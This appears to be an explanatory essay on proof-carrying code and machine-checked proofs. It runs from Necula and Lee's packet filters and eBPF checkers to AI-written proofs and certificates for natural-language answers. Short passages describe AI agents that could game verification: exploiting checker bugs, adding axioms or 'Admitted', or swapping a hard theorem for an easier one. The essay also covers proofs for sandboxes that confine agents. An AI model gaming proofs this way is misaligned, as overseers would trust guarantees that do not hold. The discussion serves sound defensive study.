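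Necula and Lee define safety using an imaginary processor that works like the real one but gets stuck before any forbidden read or write. They prove that this processor never gets stuck if the condition has a proof and the program starts in a state that satisfies the precondition. The real processor doesn't check for forbidden reads and writes, but in that case it behaves the same way.

### A four-line program

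In Necula and Lee's main example, the kernel keeps a table with one entry for each user process. Each entry has an eight-byte tag and an eight-byte data word. A process may install code in the kernel to work on its own entry. The code may read both, but it may write to the data word only if the tag is not 0.

The kernel puts the address of the entry in register r0 before it starts the code. Write M[a] for the contents of memory at address a, rd(a) for "the program may read address a" and wr(a) for "the program may write to address a". The precondition is then

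rd(r0) and rd(r0 + 8) and (if M[r0] ≠ 0, then wr(r0 + 8)).

The full version adds that r0 holds a valid 64-bit number, because addition on the processor wraps around at 2^64.

Suppose the producer sends a program that stores the value of register r1 in the data word if the tag allows it. The generator works backwards from the last line. Before a store, it requires that the program be allowed to write to that address and that the conditions for the later lines hold. Before a load, it requires that the program be allowed to read that address, and in the conditions for the later lines it replaces the loaded register with the memory contents. At a test, it requires the condition for whichever line runs next.

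| Line | Instruction | What must hold before it runs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Return | Nothing |
| 3 | Store r1 at address r0 + 8 | wr(r0 + 8) |
| 2 | If r2 = 0, skip to line 4 | If r2 ≠ 0, then wr(r0 + 8) |
| 1 | Load M[r0], the tag, into r2 | rd(r0), and if M[r0] ≠ 0, then wr(r0 + 8) |

The producer has to prove that the precondition implies the condition for line 1, whatever the registers and memory contain. Both parts of that condition already appear in the precondition, so the proof takes only a few steps.

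Now delete line 2, so that the program always stores r1. The condition for line 1 becomes

rd(r0) and wr(r0 + 8).

The first part still follows from the precondition, but the second does not, because the precondition permits the write only when the tag is not 0. If the tag is 0 and the data word is read-only, the precondition is true and wr(r0 + 8) is false. So if the axioms are sound, no valid proof can exist. A tester who tried the program only on entries with non-zero tags would have seen nothing wrong.

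Necula and Lee's own program has seven instructions and adds 1 to the data word. They deliberately made it harder to follow by loading the data before testing the tag and by reusing registers, as an optimising compiler might. The condition still required only a few permissions, which follow from the precondition, and their checker validated the proof in 1.4 milliseconds.

### Why tampering is harmless

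An attacker might alter the file before it reaches the consumer. Changing the code will usually change the condition, so the old proof no longer matches it. Changing the proof will usually make it invalid or turn it into a proof of something else. If the attacker changes both and the check still succeeds, the new program also obeys the policy, so the consumer needs no cryptography to protect itself.

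An attacker can make some changes to the program without changing the condition. For example, line 3 could store register r3 instead of r1, because the condition depends on where the program writes, not on what it writes. The original proof still passes, and the altered program is as safe as the original, but it puts the wrong number in the data word.

### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small programs that decide which incoming network packets an application should receive. A filter runs on every packet, so even a small delay adds up. The policy let a filter read only the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, and write only to the scratch area. It also allowed only forward jumps, so no filter could loop forever.

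They wrote four filters by hand in assembly language for the DEC Alpha processor:

| The filter accepts | Instructions | Size of code and proof (bytes) | Validation time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

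The sizes include a table that the checker uses to read the proof. The proofs themselves were about three times as large as the code.

Necula and Lee then ran the filters on 200,000 packets recorded from a busy university network. Equivalent filters for the Berkeley Packet Filter, which interprets each filter and checks it as it runs, were about 10 times slower. The proof-carrying filters were about 25% faster than ones protected by software fault isolation, which inserts checks around memory operations. That comparison slightly favoured fault isolation, since its filters could read a whole 2,048-byte block even if the packet was shorter.

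The last comparison was with Modula-3, a language whose compiler adds checks to keep programs within their own memory. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) reports that the proof-carrying filters ran about twice as fast as the Modula-3 versions. Every packet has at least 64 bytes, which would have made many of the compiler's checks unnecessary, but Modula-3's type system could not express this fact. The precondition for the proof-carrying filters included it.

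Checking the proof takes time at the start. The TCP filter recovered that time after 1,200 packets compared with the Berkeley version, 10,500 with Modula-3 and 28,000 with fault isolation. The network carried roughly 1,000 packets per second, so even 28,000 took only about half a minute. But all four filters were short and had no loops, so they avoided the hardest part of the method.

### Loops and the size of proofs

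If a program can jump back to an earlier line, a generator that followed every jump would never finish. The producer therefore has to attach a loop invariant to each loop. The invariant is a statement that holds every time the program reaches the top of the loop, such as Beyer's bound of 255·i on a running total.

Necula and Lee (1998), in *The Design and Implementation of a Certifying Compiler*, give the example of a loop that adds up an array. A counter i starts at 0 and increases by 1 until it reaches the array's length. Leaving aside the types of the variables, the invariant is i ≥ 0, and the producer has to prove three things:

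- The invariant holds at the start, since 0 ≥ 0.
- If i ≥ 0 and i is less than the length, the program may read element i.
- The invariant still holds after the counter increases, since i + 1 ≥ 0.

The consumer can use the invariant without trusting it, because a bad invariant can get a safe program rejected but cannot get an unsafe one accepted. A false invariant, such as i ≥ 1, fails at the start because i is 0. An invariant that is true but too weak, such as i ≥ −5, leaves the second statement unprovable because it doesn't rule out reading element −3.

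Invariants also help keep proofs short. Each test splits the condition into two cases, and both may include the whole condition for the code that follows. With 20 tests in a row, the final condition could appear over a million times. The producer can avoid this by placing an invariant partway through, which splits the program into pieces with separate proofs. As of 1996, Necula and Lee had not run into the problem, but they noted that they were writing their programs by hand and that people tend to avoid code with many tests in a row.

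Proofs also grow long because their stored form repeats the same formulas. In Necula's later textbook chapter, also called *Proof-Carrying Code*, the standard encoding of a proof that a formula F implies "F and F" contains six copies of F. The producer can leave out all six, and the checker fills them in from the condition it has computed itself.

### Who writes the proof

Necula and Lee regarded automatic proof generation as one of the most serious obstacles to widespread use of proof-carrying code. No algorithm can find a proof for every safe program. Their own theorem prover took 5 to 10 seconds for a packet filter and sometimes got stuck until the programmer gave it another fact about arithmetic. It could not find loop invariants, so they had to write one themselves to certify a 39-instruction routine that computes a checksum for network packets. That routine ran twice as fast as the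 operating system's standard version.

A producer can make the proof easier by adding a check to the program. If the code tests that i is within the array's bounds before reading element i, the proof that the read is safe is trivial, but the test adds time to every run.

Certifying compilers automated this work for programs written in a type-safe language. Such a language rules out forbidden memory accesses, so the compiler has the information it needs to write the invariants. Necula and Lee's 1998 compiler, Touchstone, translated a safe subset of C into Alpha machine code, and a separate prover then produced the proof. On eight test programs, the proofs were on average 2.5 times the size of the code. Proving took 22% of the total time, while generating the conditions and checking the proofs took 6%. The code ran about 10% faster than the output of one ordinary C compiler and about 12% slower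 than that of another. In two of the programs, Touchstone could not show that every array access was safe, so it left some run-time checks in place.

The simplest and most widely used form of the idea is bytecode verification. A Java compiler produces bytecode, an intermediate language that includes type information, and the computer that receives the bytecode can check this information before running it. Necula counts the bytecode verifiers for Java and Microsoft's .NET as forms of proof-carrying code, with the type information taking the place of a full proof. But these types are too simple to express the kernel-table policy, and Java has to check array bounds while the program runs.

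Work on packet filters has since returned to explicit proofs. Linux lets users load small programs into its kernel in a format called eBPF, which grew out of the Berkeley Packet Filter. The kernel analyses each program itself and rejects any that it cannot show to be safe. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example in which a program writes n bytes to an 800-byte buffer, then at most 800 − n more after them. The second write can't go past the end of the buffer, but the kernel tracks n and 800 − n separately. Since each could be as large as 800, it calculates that the program might reach byte 1,600.

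Sun (2025), in *[PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf*, proposed a change to Linux for such cases. The kernel computes the condition it could not establish and passes it to an ordinary program, which returns a proof for the kernel to check. With this change, the kernel accepted 403 of 512 previously rejected test programs. The programs that search for proofs can have more than 500,000 lines, but the kernel has to trust only a checker of about 5,000 lines. For the 800-byte buffer, the proof has 33 steps.

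### Reducing the trusted base

The verification-condition generator belongs to the trusted base. If it has a bug, the consumer may check a valid proof of the wrong formula. Appel (2001), in *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, reports that the generator in one system, from Cedilla Systems, had 23,000 lines of C. The typing rules in these systems were also part of the policy, and only people had checked their soundness proofs.

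Appel's version removes the generator from the trusted base. Instead, the consumer defines in logic what each machine instruction does to the registers and memory. *A Semantic Model of Types and Machine Instructions for Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel and Felty, 1999) uses a simplified machine in which the hexadecimal number 2210 means "load into register 2 the word at the address in register 1". The definition of a load requires that the program be allowed to read the address. If it isn't, the machine has no next state. A program is safe if every state it can reach has a next state.

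The producer then has to prove that the bytes it sent are safe in this sense. The consumer can state that claim directly, without a large program to derive it. The backward rules from the four-line example and the typing rules become lemmas that the producer has to prove. This also lets producers use different programming languages under the same policy, since each can prove the rules for its own language.

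In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, Appel and three colleagues reduced the trusted base to fewer than 2,700 lines of code. The producer has much more work to do. Appel's group had written about 30,000 lines of machine-checked proofs by 2001, and according to Princeton University's history of the project, *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, it took until 2005 to combine all the parts.

The proof checker can also be wrong. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the checker that Sun had proposed for Linux. For some kinds of proof step, the checker read the premises but accepted whatever conclusion the producer had supplied. They showed that an attacker could exploit the bugs to get an unsafe program into the kernel. They wrote a replacement, Keel, and used Lean to prove that it accepts only valid proofs and handles memory correctly. Keel was also 1.3 times faster overall. Its trusted base still includes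 the C compiler and the part of the kernel that computes the condition.

### What a safety policy leaves out

Policies can cover more than memory. Necula's chapter describes one that forbids a program from sending anything over the network after reading a local file. The generator records these actions, and before each "send" it requires that no "read" has taken place. The delivery company could use this policy to stop a route planner from leaking the customer list. The policy would also reject a harmless planner that reads a local map and then requests traffic data, so the company might have to write a more detailed one. *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) treats the policy as a central design problem, because it has to cover every instruction and every kernel function a program can call, and be updated as these change.

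A program can satisfy a safety policy, however detailed, and still be wrong, like the altered program that stored the wrong register. While developing Touchstone, Necula and Lee found many compiler bugs through its safety checks, but the checks missed one that produced incorrect code without breaking the type rules.

To rule out such errors, the company would need a specification of correct routes and a proof that the planner meets it. The company can apply the same safety policy to every program it runs, but it couldn't use the route specification to check its payroll software.

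## AI-written programs with machine-checked proofs

Until recently, few organisations could afford a proof that a whole program does what it should. The usual example is seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C. Its developers proved that it meets its specification for every input. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the proof took 20 person-years and is 200,000 lines long. Language models can now write proofs of that length in days or weeks, so the harder task is often deciding what to prove.

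An early step was *Proof-Carrying Code Completions* (2024), by Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford. In their design, a model on a server completes a user's program and the user's own computer checks the proof that comes with it. A tool places a condition before every potentially dangerous call, so the user doesn't have to write any logic. The model has to prove each condition. In their demonstration, the model wrote file-handling code in Dafny that provably avoided a common flaw that lets a program reach files outside its own folder.

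### Proposing, checking and revising

Most current systems pair a model with a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), which checks each step of a formal proof and, when a step fails, shows what remains to be proved.

Suppose a model writes a sorting routine that inserts numbers one at a time into their places in an ordered list. To prove that the result is always in order, the model has to show that inserting a number x keeps an ordered list ordered. If x is larger than the first number y, the new list is y followed by the result of inserting x into the rest. The model's first proof stops there, so the proof assistant rejects it and displays the open goal, that y is no larger than the first number of that result. The model adds a short lemma stating that this number is either x or the first number of the rest, and the second attempt passes.

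Earlier systems built a strategy around this loop, such as predicting one proof step at a time, and proved between about 12% and 48% of the theorems they attempted. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) drops the strategy. Its system, Aria, gives a whole lemma to Claude Code, a general programming agent. If Rocq rejects the proof, Aria returns the failing step and the open goal to the agent, which may try up to 30 times.

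Aria proved all 4,257 lemmas selected from the core of Iris, a library for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. It also proved all 217 lemmas about the safety of parts of Rust's standard library, and all 318 in a library where an earlier system had proved about one in eight. People had already published proofs of these lemmas, so some may have been in the model's training data. Aria also proved another 72 lemmas that nobody had yet carried over from Rocq to Lean, for which this is less of a concern. In every case, people had already worked out the statements.

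### From lemmas to whole programs

Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an earlier period, when Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps but needed a person to act as project manager. By February 2026, one person could manage a large proof this way. Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, had Claude Code prove the correctness of a compiler stage that names every intermediate result in a program. Human experts had spent several months on a 5,300-line proof for a similar stage. With that proof as a template, Claude produced about 7,800 lines in roughly 96 hours. Paraskevopoulou guided Claude and reviewed the results but wrote none of the proof. The theorem covers only programs that finish, and Claude found a counterexample showing that the template's argument for programs that run forever does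 not carry over.

In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, Fang and Xiong (2026) removed the human manager. Their agent worked from written requirements to build an interpreter for the 47 basic instructions of RISC-V, an open processor design. It wrote 1,859 lines of Rocq, which contain the interpreter's core, properties of each instruction, and proofs of those properties. A separate tool translated the core into 2,848 lines of C++. Input and output are handled by 88 more lines of C++, which are unverified. The agent finished within 30 minutes.

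The same agent ran out of time when it had to use Dafny, which passes its proof obligations to an automatic solver. When the solver timed out, the agent got no useful reason and kept guessing. In Rocq, each failure left it a specific goal to work on. One run with each tool is weak evidence for preferring Rocq, but the explanation fits Aria's success with precise error messages.

Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, had Claude verify software that people already use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. These libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that run a library on automatically generated inputs and check for failures. Claude had to prove that no input under 64 MB could make such a program crash, misuse memory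 or fail one of its own internal checks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude did this for 239 test programs in a few weeks.

The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed, because a proof cannot be completed where the code is wrong.

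The few weeks spent on 123 libraries and the 20 person-years spent on one kernel aren't directly comparable, because the two efforts proved different things. The seL4 proof covers everything the kernel is supposed to do, while a library proved never to crash may still return wrong results. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that mistakes in a program's logic rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. OpenNET also reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard, a result closer to seL4's.

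### An ordered list may not be a sorted one

The model's proof about its sorting routine established only that the output is in order. Write f(L) for the list that the routine returns for the input L. The specification was

for every L and all positions i < j, f(L)[i] ≤ f(L)[j].

As mentioned earlier, a routine that always returns an empty list meets this specification. The proof takes one line, because an empty list has no two numbers to compare, and the proof assistant is right to accept it. Adding requirements rules out some wrong outputs but not others, as the input 3, 1, 3 shows:

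| Requirements on the output | A wrong output that meets them |
|---|---|
| It is in order | The empty list |
| It is in order and as long as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| As above, and each of its numbers comes from the input | 1, 1, 1 |
| As above, and each number in the input appears in it | 1, 1, 3 |
| It is in order, and each number appears exactly as often as in the input | None |

The last row adds the missing permutation clause:

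for every L and every number v, count(v, f(L)) = count(v, L).

Together, the two clauses allow only one output, here 1, 3, 3. The routine that inserts numbers one at a time meets both clauses, because each insertion adds its number once and removes nothing.

Even this specification does not limit the running time. A routine that tries every arrangement until it finds an ordered one also satisfies it. With 20 different numbers there are about 2.4 × 10^18 arrangements, and trying them all at a billion per second would take 77 years.

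A theorem can also be useless because nothing satisfies its assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give the example of a deliberately false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 9 · 5 = 45. A model that translates mathematics into Lean wrote the claim with x as a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so any conclusion follows from that assumption, including 3^(x+2) = 51.

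### When the model also writes the specification

If nobody at the delivery company can write a formal specification, the staff will probably ask the model for one. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models write specifications for 581 programming-contest problems in Verus, a tool that verifies Rust programs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 77.8% right, other leading models got 51% to 58%, and open models got 21% to 26%. The models often failed to write correct specifications for problems they could solve with correct code.

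One example is finding the first place where a number occurs in a sorted list. In the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, the number 20 first occurs at position 1, counting from 0. A specification that accepts any position holding a 20 would also allow position 3. Another faulty specification assumes that every number in the list is larger than the one before. A program can meet that specification and still fail on this list, because the proof covers only lists without repeats.

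In Fang and Xiong's project, the same underlying model wrote the program, the properties and the proofs, and no person reviewed any of them. Some of the properties were well chosen. For a jump instruction, for example, the agent proved that the jump goes to the right address and that all other registers and memory stay unchanged. Without the second property, an instruction that jumped to the right address but corrupted another register could still pass. After repeated failures, the agent is allowed to rewrite the theorem as well as the proof if it decides that the theorem departs from the requirement. This lets it correct a mistaken theorem, but also replace a difficult theorem with an easier one.

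Testing gave only limited protection against such errors. The interpreter passed 265 tests, but the same model had written both. Fang and Xiong also fuzzed the interpreter for 12 hours with 98.2 million inputs and found no crashes or hangs, but that fuzzing would not have caught an instruction that computed the wrong number.

A model that reads faulty code before writing the specification may copy the fault into the specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined specifications that models wrote for incorrect programs. Only about a quarter of the programs received a well-formed specification that matched the original requirement. Few of the incorrect programs passed verification, and those that did usually passed because the specification described what the code did, not because it was too weak.

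The model may also prove its theorem about a program that differs from the original. If it translates code from an ordinary language into Lean, it could leave out an error case, and the proof would still pass. Tolmach and Klaus describe a benchmark test in which Claude had to write a formal model of Etcd, a database that uses the Raft algorithm. Claude returned essentially the model printed in the original Raft paper, and that model bore little resemblance to Etcd's code. Formal models written by leading AI models in this benchmark scored nearly 100% for syntax but about 46% for agreement with the real system.

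### The code and hardware around the proof

A proof about one part of a program depends on how the other parts behave. For example, Cryspen's formally verified cryptographic library produced wrong outputs because of a bug in a supporting layer that gives the library access to special processor instructions. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) argues that users had no reason to care which layer had failed, and criticises Cryspen for announcing the bug only in a security database. A week later, Bhargavan wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) that Cryspen was revising its documentation to state its guarantees more precisely.

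A second case is SP1 Hypercube, a system that proves a program ran correctly on a simulated RISC-V processor. In October 2025 its developer, Succinct, announced a project to verify all of the processor's core components in Lean. Gunton reports that the work established strong security properties for parts of the system, but that reviewers later found previously unknown gaps.

Verifying the machine code itself leaves fewer assumptions outside the proof. A proof about source code usually assumes that the compiler works, or, in Fang and Xiong's case, that the tool translating Rocq into C++ does. A proof about the binary needs neither assumption and can be written for a program in any programming language. Anthropic and Theorem took this approach for RISC-V. In October 2026 the security company Zellic announced what it believes is the first such published proof for a complete Linux program on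 x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, notes that x86 is harder to describe formally than RISC-V but much more widely used.

The proof depends on the description of the processor and the operating system. For the 123 libraries, Claude worked with a simulated RISC-V machine that runs one thread at a time and has a fixed amount of memory. A company running the same library on an x86 server with several threads would be using a different binary under conditions the proof does not cover. The proof also would not apply if a memory chip flipped a bit.

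A program can leak secrets through its running time even if every output is correct. For example, a program that compares a password letter by letter and stops at the first mismatch takes slightly longer when more of the opening letters are right, so an attacker who measures the time could work out the password one letter at a time. A proof about outputs does not rule this out unless the specification also covers running time.

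### Trusting the proof assistant

Lean and Rocq are large programs, but only a small part of each, the kernel, determines whether a proof is valid. The rest of the program and the AI model help produce a detailed low-level proof, and the kernel checks each step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, concludes that it does not matter if models "hallucinate nonsense", because the checker will reject any invalid proof and the agent will have to try again. He adds that the checker is small and itself verified, so it is virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past it.

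Real checkers have had serious bugs. Rocq's developers keep a public list of critical ones, some of which made it possible to prove a false statement, and the checker that Sun proposed for Linux had similar flaws. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, reports that when people discuss new Lean proofs, they now consider that a model may have exploited an unknown kernel bug, though he cites no case in which one did. An AI agent is more likely than a human mathematician to stumble on such a bug, because it can make thousands of attempts and keeps whatever passes.

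Even a kernel without bugs accepts axioms without proof. Most mathematics in Lean needs only three axioms, and a command lists those that any theorem depends on. An agent that can add its own axioms could assume what it has to prove. Rocq also has a command, Admitted, that accepts a theorem without a proof. Aria therefore blocks any edit that contains this command or a new axiom, and it checks that the agent has not dropped or altered any of the lemmas.

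A user can also check the finished proof on another machine. Keles writes that a tool called comparator is becoming the standard for new Lean proofs. It compares the theorem with a trusted copy of the statement, checks which axioms the proof uses, and runs the proof through the kernel again. If the user adds a second kernel, written by different people, a false proof is accepted only if it passes both.

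### Checking the specification

Tests are weak evidence that a program is correct, but they can quickly expose a bad specification. A single test would show that the first sorting specification is wrong, because it accepts 0, 0, 0 as the output for the input 3, 1, 3. Agarwal and colleagues automated this kind of check by turning each specification into a program and running it on correct and incorrect answers. They included inputs that contestants had devised to break one another's programs, which exposed faults that the contests' official tests had missed. A language model that judged the specifications by reading them missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught.

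*VerusEval* (2026) adds a safeguard to this kind of test by crediting a specification for rejecting a wrong output only if the specification first accepts the input. Otherwise, a specification could get credit just for excluding the input as invalid.

Another check is to prove that a program with a known bug violates the specification. Google DeepMind did this in November 2026 for Signal, the encrypted messaging app. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, describe AI agents that proved Signal's core cryptographic protections in Lean, down to the machine instructions. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the team also restored two old bugs in test versions of the program. The proofs showed that each version violated a security theorem, which would have been impossible if the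 theorem were too weak to exclude those bugs. However, two bugs are a small sample, and the specification may still miss other kinds.

People can also read the specification, which is usually much shorter than the proof. The Signal proof has about 6.5 million lines, but readers have to trust only about 26,000 lines of definitions and security statements. Reading 26,000 lines of logic is still a lot of work, and models do not make it easier. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, writing the trusted definitions was harder than writing the proofs. Claude's definitions worked but were hard to read, and the team spent most of its time revising them so that a person could check each line.

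The best way to keep a specification from copying the program's mistakes is to take it from a source other than the program. The fuzz tests that became specifications for the 123 libraries existed before Claude started, and the zlib standard is older than the code that Claude checked against it. The delivery company could likewise write its own rules for a valid timetable before any model writes the scheduling program.

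### How far formal guarantees reach

Supporters of wider verification start with security. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* attributes 70% of all security vulnerabilities to memory-safety bugs, and a proof can rule out all such bugs in a given program. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that if AI makes proofs easy to produce, security may no longer depend on racing to patch the next flaw. Kleppmann would prefer AI-written code with a proof of correctness to handwritten code.

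Machine-checked proofs are attractive for AI safety because a correct proof holds however capable the program's author or attacker is. A natural use for them is in the software that confines an AI agent. A rule such as "the agent cannot write outside this folder" is short enough for a person to read, and a proof that the software enforces it would cover everything the agent might try, as long as the hardware and the rest of the trusted base behaved as described.

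*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, extends the idea to an AI system's effects on the world. The proposal has three parts: a mathematical model of how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the system meets the specification within that model. The proof can establish a limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

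Keles is optimistic about formal verification but objects to calling a whole program "formally verified", and wants people to name the properties proved and everything the proof relies on. Anyone can reproduce the failure described in a bug report, but a proof is a claim about every case, and a single mistake in its definitions can invalidate that claim. When experts took years to verify a program, their reputations and peer review gave others some reason to trust the definitions, though people still found bugs in the verified programs. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, which is far more than reviewers can examine in the same way.

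His other objection is that some software has no precise standard of correctness. He compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can specify what the engine must do, but a good seat depends partly on taste. He thinks people can prove particular properties of an interface, but not that the whole interface is correct.

Claims about a program's effects on the physical world are also hard to prove. Suppose the delivery company wanted a proof that a self-driving van will almost never hit a pedestrian. "Hit a pedestrian" is easier to define than good leasing advice, but the proof would also need a model of the brakes, the sensors, the road and the people on it. Engineers can test that model against measurements, but no proof assistant can confirm that it is complete. If the model leaves out black ice, the van can still skid into someone even though the theorem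 is true.

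## Certificates for answers written in natural language

Most answers that people want from AI models are in ordinary language, not programs or theorems. A single paragraph can mix claims that a fixed program can check with claims that it can't. A certificate can cover only the checkable claims, so the reader needs to know which ones those are.

### A paragraph of tax advice

Suppose Maria, who lives in the United States and files a joint tax return with her husband, asks a model in autumn 2025 how much state and local tax they can deduct. The model gives this answer, in which the quoted rule is simplified:

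> You will pay $45,000 in state and local taxes this year, but you can deduct only $25,000. The official limit is "$40,000, less 30% of income above $500,000, but never below $10,000". Your income is $550,000, so your limit is $40,000 − 0.3 × $50,000 = $25,000. You should ask your employer to pay your December bonus in January, because each $1,000 of income you postpone raises the limit by $300.

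The answer has five kinds of content:

| Part of the answer | Possible witness | What stays unverified |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | The place in the official text where the words appear | Whether this is the right rule for Maria |
| Arithmetic | The calculation itself | Whether it is the right calculation |
| Application of the rule | A proof that a formal version of the rule gives $25,000 | Whether the formal version matches the law |
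| Facts about Maria | Signed documents, such as a wage statement | Whether they are true and complete |
| Advice about the bonus | None | Whether Maria should follow it |

The third row requires someone to have written the rule as a program. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) used language models to translate US tax forms and their instructions into more than 10,000 lines of Lean, with a separate function for each calculated box. The function for this deduction gives $25,000 for a joint return with Maria's figures. For a married person who files separately, it halves the $40,000, the $500,000 and the $10,000, so the same income gives a deduction of $5,000. If the model wrongly assumes that Maria files jointly, its answer is $20,000 too high, even though the quotation and the arithmetic both pass their checks.

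The advice about the bonus contains one checkable claim, that postponing $1,000 raises the limit by $300. This follows from the rule as long as Maria's income stays above $500,000. Whether she should postpone the bonus can't be checked against a published rule, because it also depends on next year's income and how soon she needs the money.

Readers also need to see which claims passed. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) proposes a method for figures taken from data. The software that displays the answer compares each number with a structured record and marks it as verified if the two agree under a stated policy, such as one that allows rounding. All other numbers stay unmarked. Because the display software adds the mark, the model cannot mark a number it has invented as verified.

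### Proof-carrying output

*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) extends proof-carrying code from programs to individual answers. In this framework, a named authority publishes a predicate φ, a yes-or-no test on an input x and an output y. The predicate must be decidable, meaning that some algorithm always finishes and returns the correct result. An answer y complies if φ(x, y) = 1.

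For Maria, x would contain her filing status, income and taxes paid, taken from signed documents, and y would be $25,000. The tax authority's φ would test whether y is the deduction that its rule gives for x. The process then has four steps:

1. The AI system returns y with a formal proof that φ(x, y) = 1.
2. An independent validator checks the proof.
3. Before acting on the answer, Maria records a commitment to the question, the specification, the answer, the proof, the validator's version and the time. She records it on an append-only ledger, which accepts new entries but never changes old ones.
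4. If an auditor asks, she reveals the proof, and the auditor compares it with the commitment.

Like the root hash in Kilian's protocol, the commitment fixes its contents without revealing them. Nobody can later substitute a different answer or backdate the proof. Avni and colleagues regard this record as their main security contribution, because a formal proof does not show when somebody checked it. For a rule as short as Maria's, the record may be more useful than the proof, since a checker could recompute the deduction.

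The three case studies cover tax computation, compliance by self-driving vehicles, and the transparency of recommendations. Their implementations use Rocq and signal temporal logic, a language for requirements on measurements over time. For example, a rule in this logic could require a van to slow to under 50 km/h within two seconds whenever the gap to the vehicle ahead falls below 20 metres.

Avni and colleagues exclude free-form prose, the authenticity of the inputs, and the correctness of the specification. A proof for Maria would therefore cover the $25,000 figure but not the paragraph around it. It would not show that her wage statement was genuine or that φ matched the law.

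If the tax office publishes the formal rule itself, Maria doesn't have to trust a model's translation, although the office's programmers could still have misread the law. France already computes its income tax from rules written in a special-purpose language called M. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (2020) formally defined the language and proved a basic safety property of it in Rocq. At the time, outsiders were still far from able to reproduce the state's calculation.

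### Proofs about the steps around a model

Many AI products surround a language model with ordinary programs that retrieve documents, combine scores and carry out actions. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, draws a trust boundary between the model and these programs, using Lean to prove properties of the programs and taking the model's outputs as given. Koomullil calls this computational verification, as opposed to semantic verification, which would have to establish that the product's advice is right.

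One of the certificates determines whether the user sees an answer. A model splits the answer into weighted claims, and a model also scores how strongly each retrieved document supports or contradicts each claim. A program then labels each claim supported, contradicted, contested (strong evidence both ways) or unknown. It releases the answer only if supported claims carry enough of the total weight and contradicted or contested claims carry little.

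Suppose the model had told Maria that her limit was $40,000, leaving out the reduction for high incomes. A newspaper article might support this claim while the official instructions contradict it. A system that looked only for support would accept the claim, but Koomullil's program would label it contested. If the claim carried a quarter of the weight and the threshold was 10%, the program would withhold the answer. Lean guarantees that the program applies the threshold correctly, but not that the model detected the contradiction.

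Koomullil names five assumptions that no proof can remove: paraphrases keep their meaning, the scores for support and contradiction are right, the separate claims add up to the original answer, the confidence given to each reasoning step is justified, and repeated samples from the model are independent. An auditor can ask for evidence for each one.

In a test on HotpotQA, a set of questions that draw on several documents, the certificate caught every contradiction that Koomullil had inserted, with a false-block rate of 6.4%. A simpler method based on text similarity caught them all only at a false-block rate of 26.6%. Koomullil had revised the hypotheses over earlier versions of this test, so a repeat on new data would be more convincing. The 100% catch rate also covers only one set of inserted errors, so it is weak evidence about the soundness error.

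A second certificate checks an agent's actions against conditions that people wrote in advance. It blocked 67% of inserted unsafe file operations, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden patterns, but the target was 95%. The proofs were valid, but the rest got through because the conditions didn't cover them.

*ProofSketcher* (Kommuru, Khanvilkar and Parekh, 2026) applies formal checking to the reasoning itself. The model writes an outline in which each step has a label, such as "case split" or "induction", and a small trusted program turns each step into exact statements to prove. For a case split on whether Maria's income exceeds $500,000, the program would produce one statement for each case. The program proves these statements itself or sends them to a solver that must return a certificate. When a step fails, the model rewrites only that step.

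ProofSketcher proved 92.2% of the problems in miniF2F, a collection of competition mathematics, and 44.6% of those in ProofNet, which covers undergraduate mathematics. An earlier system, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, reached 88.9% and 37.1%. ProofSketcher also proved 58.3% of a third benchmark, drawn from Lean's mathematical library. But it starts from a formal statement, so somebody still has to translate the prose into one, and these results do not measure how well a model would do that.

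### Valid proofs of mistranslated claims

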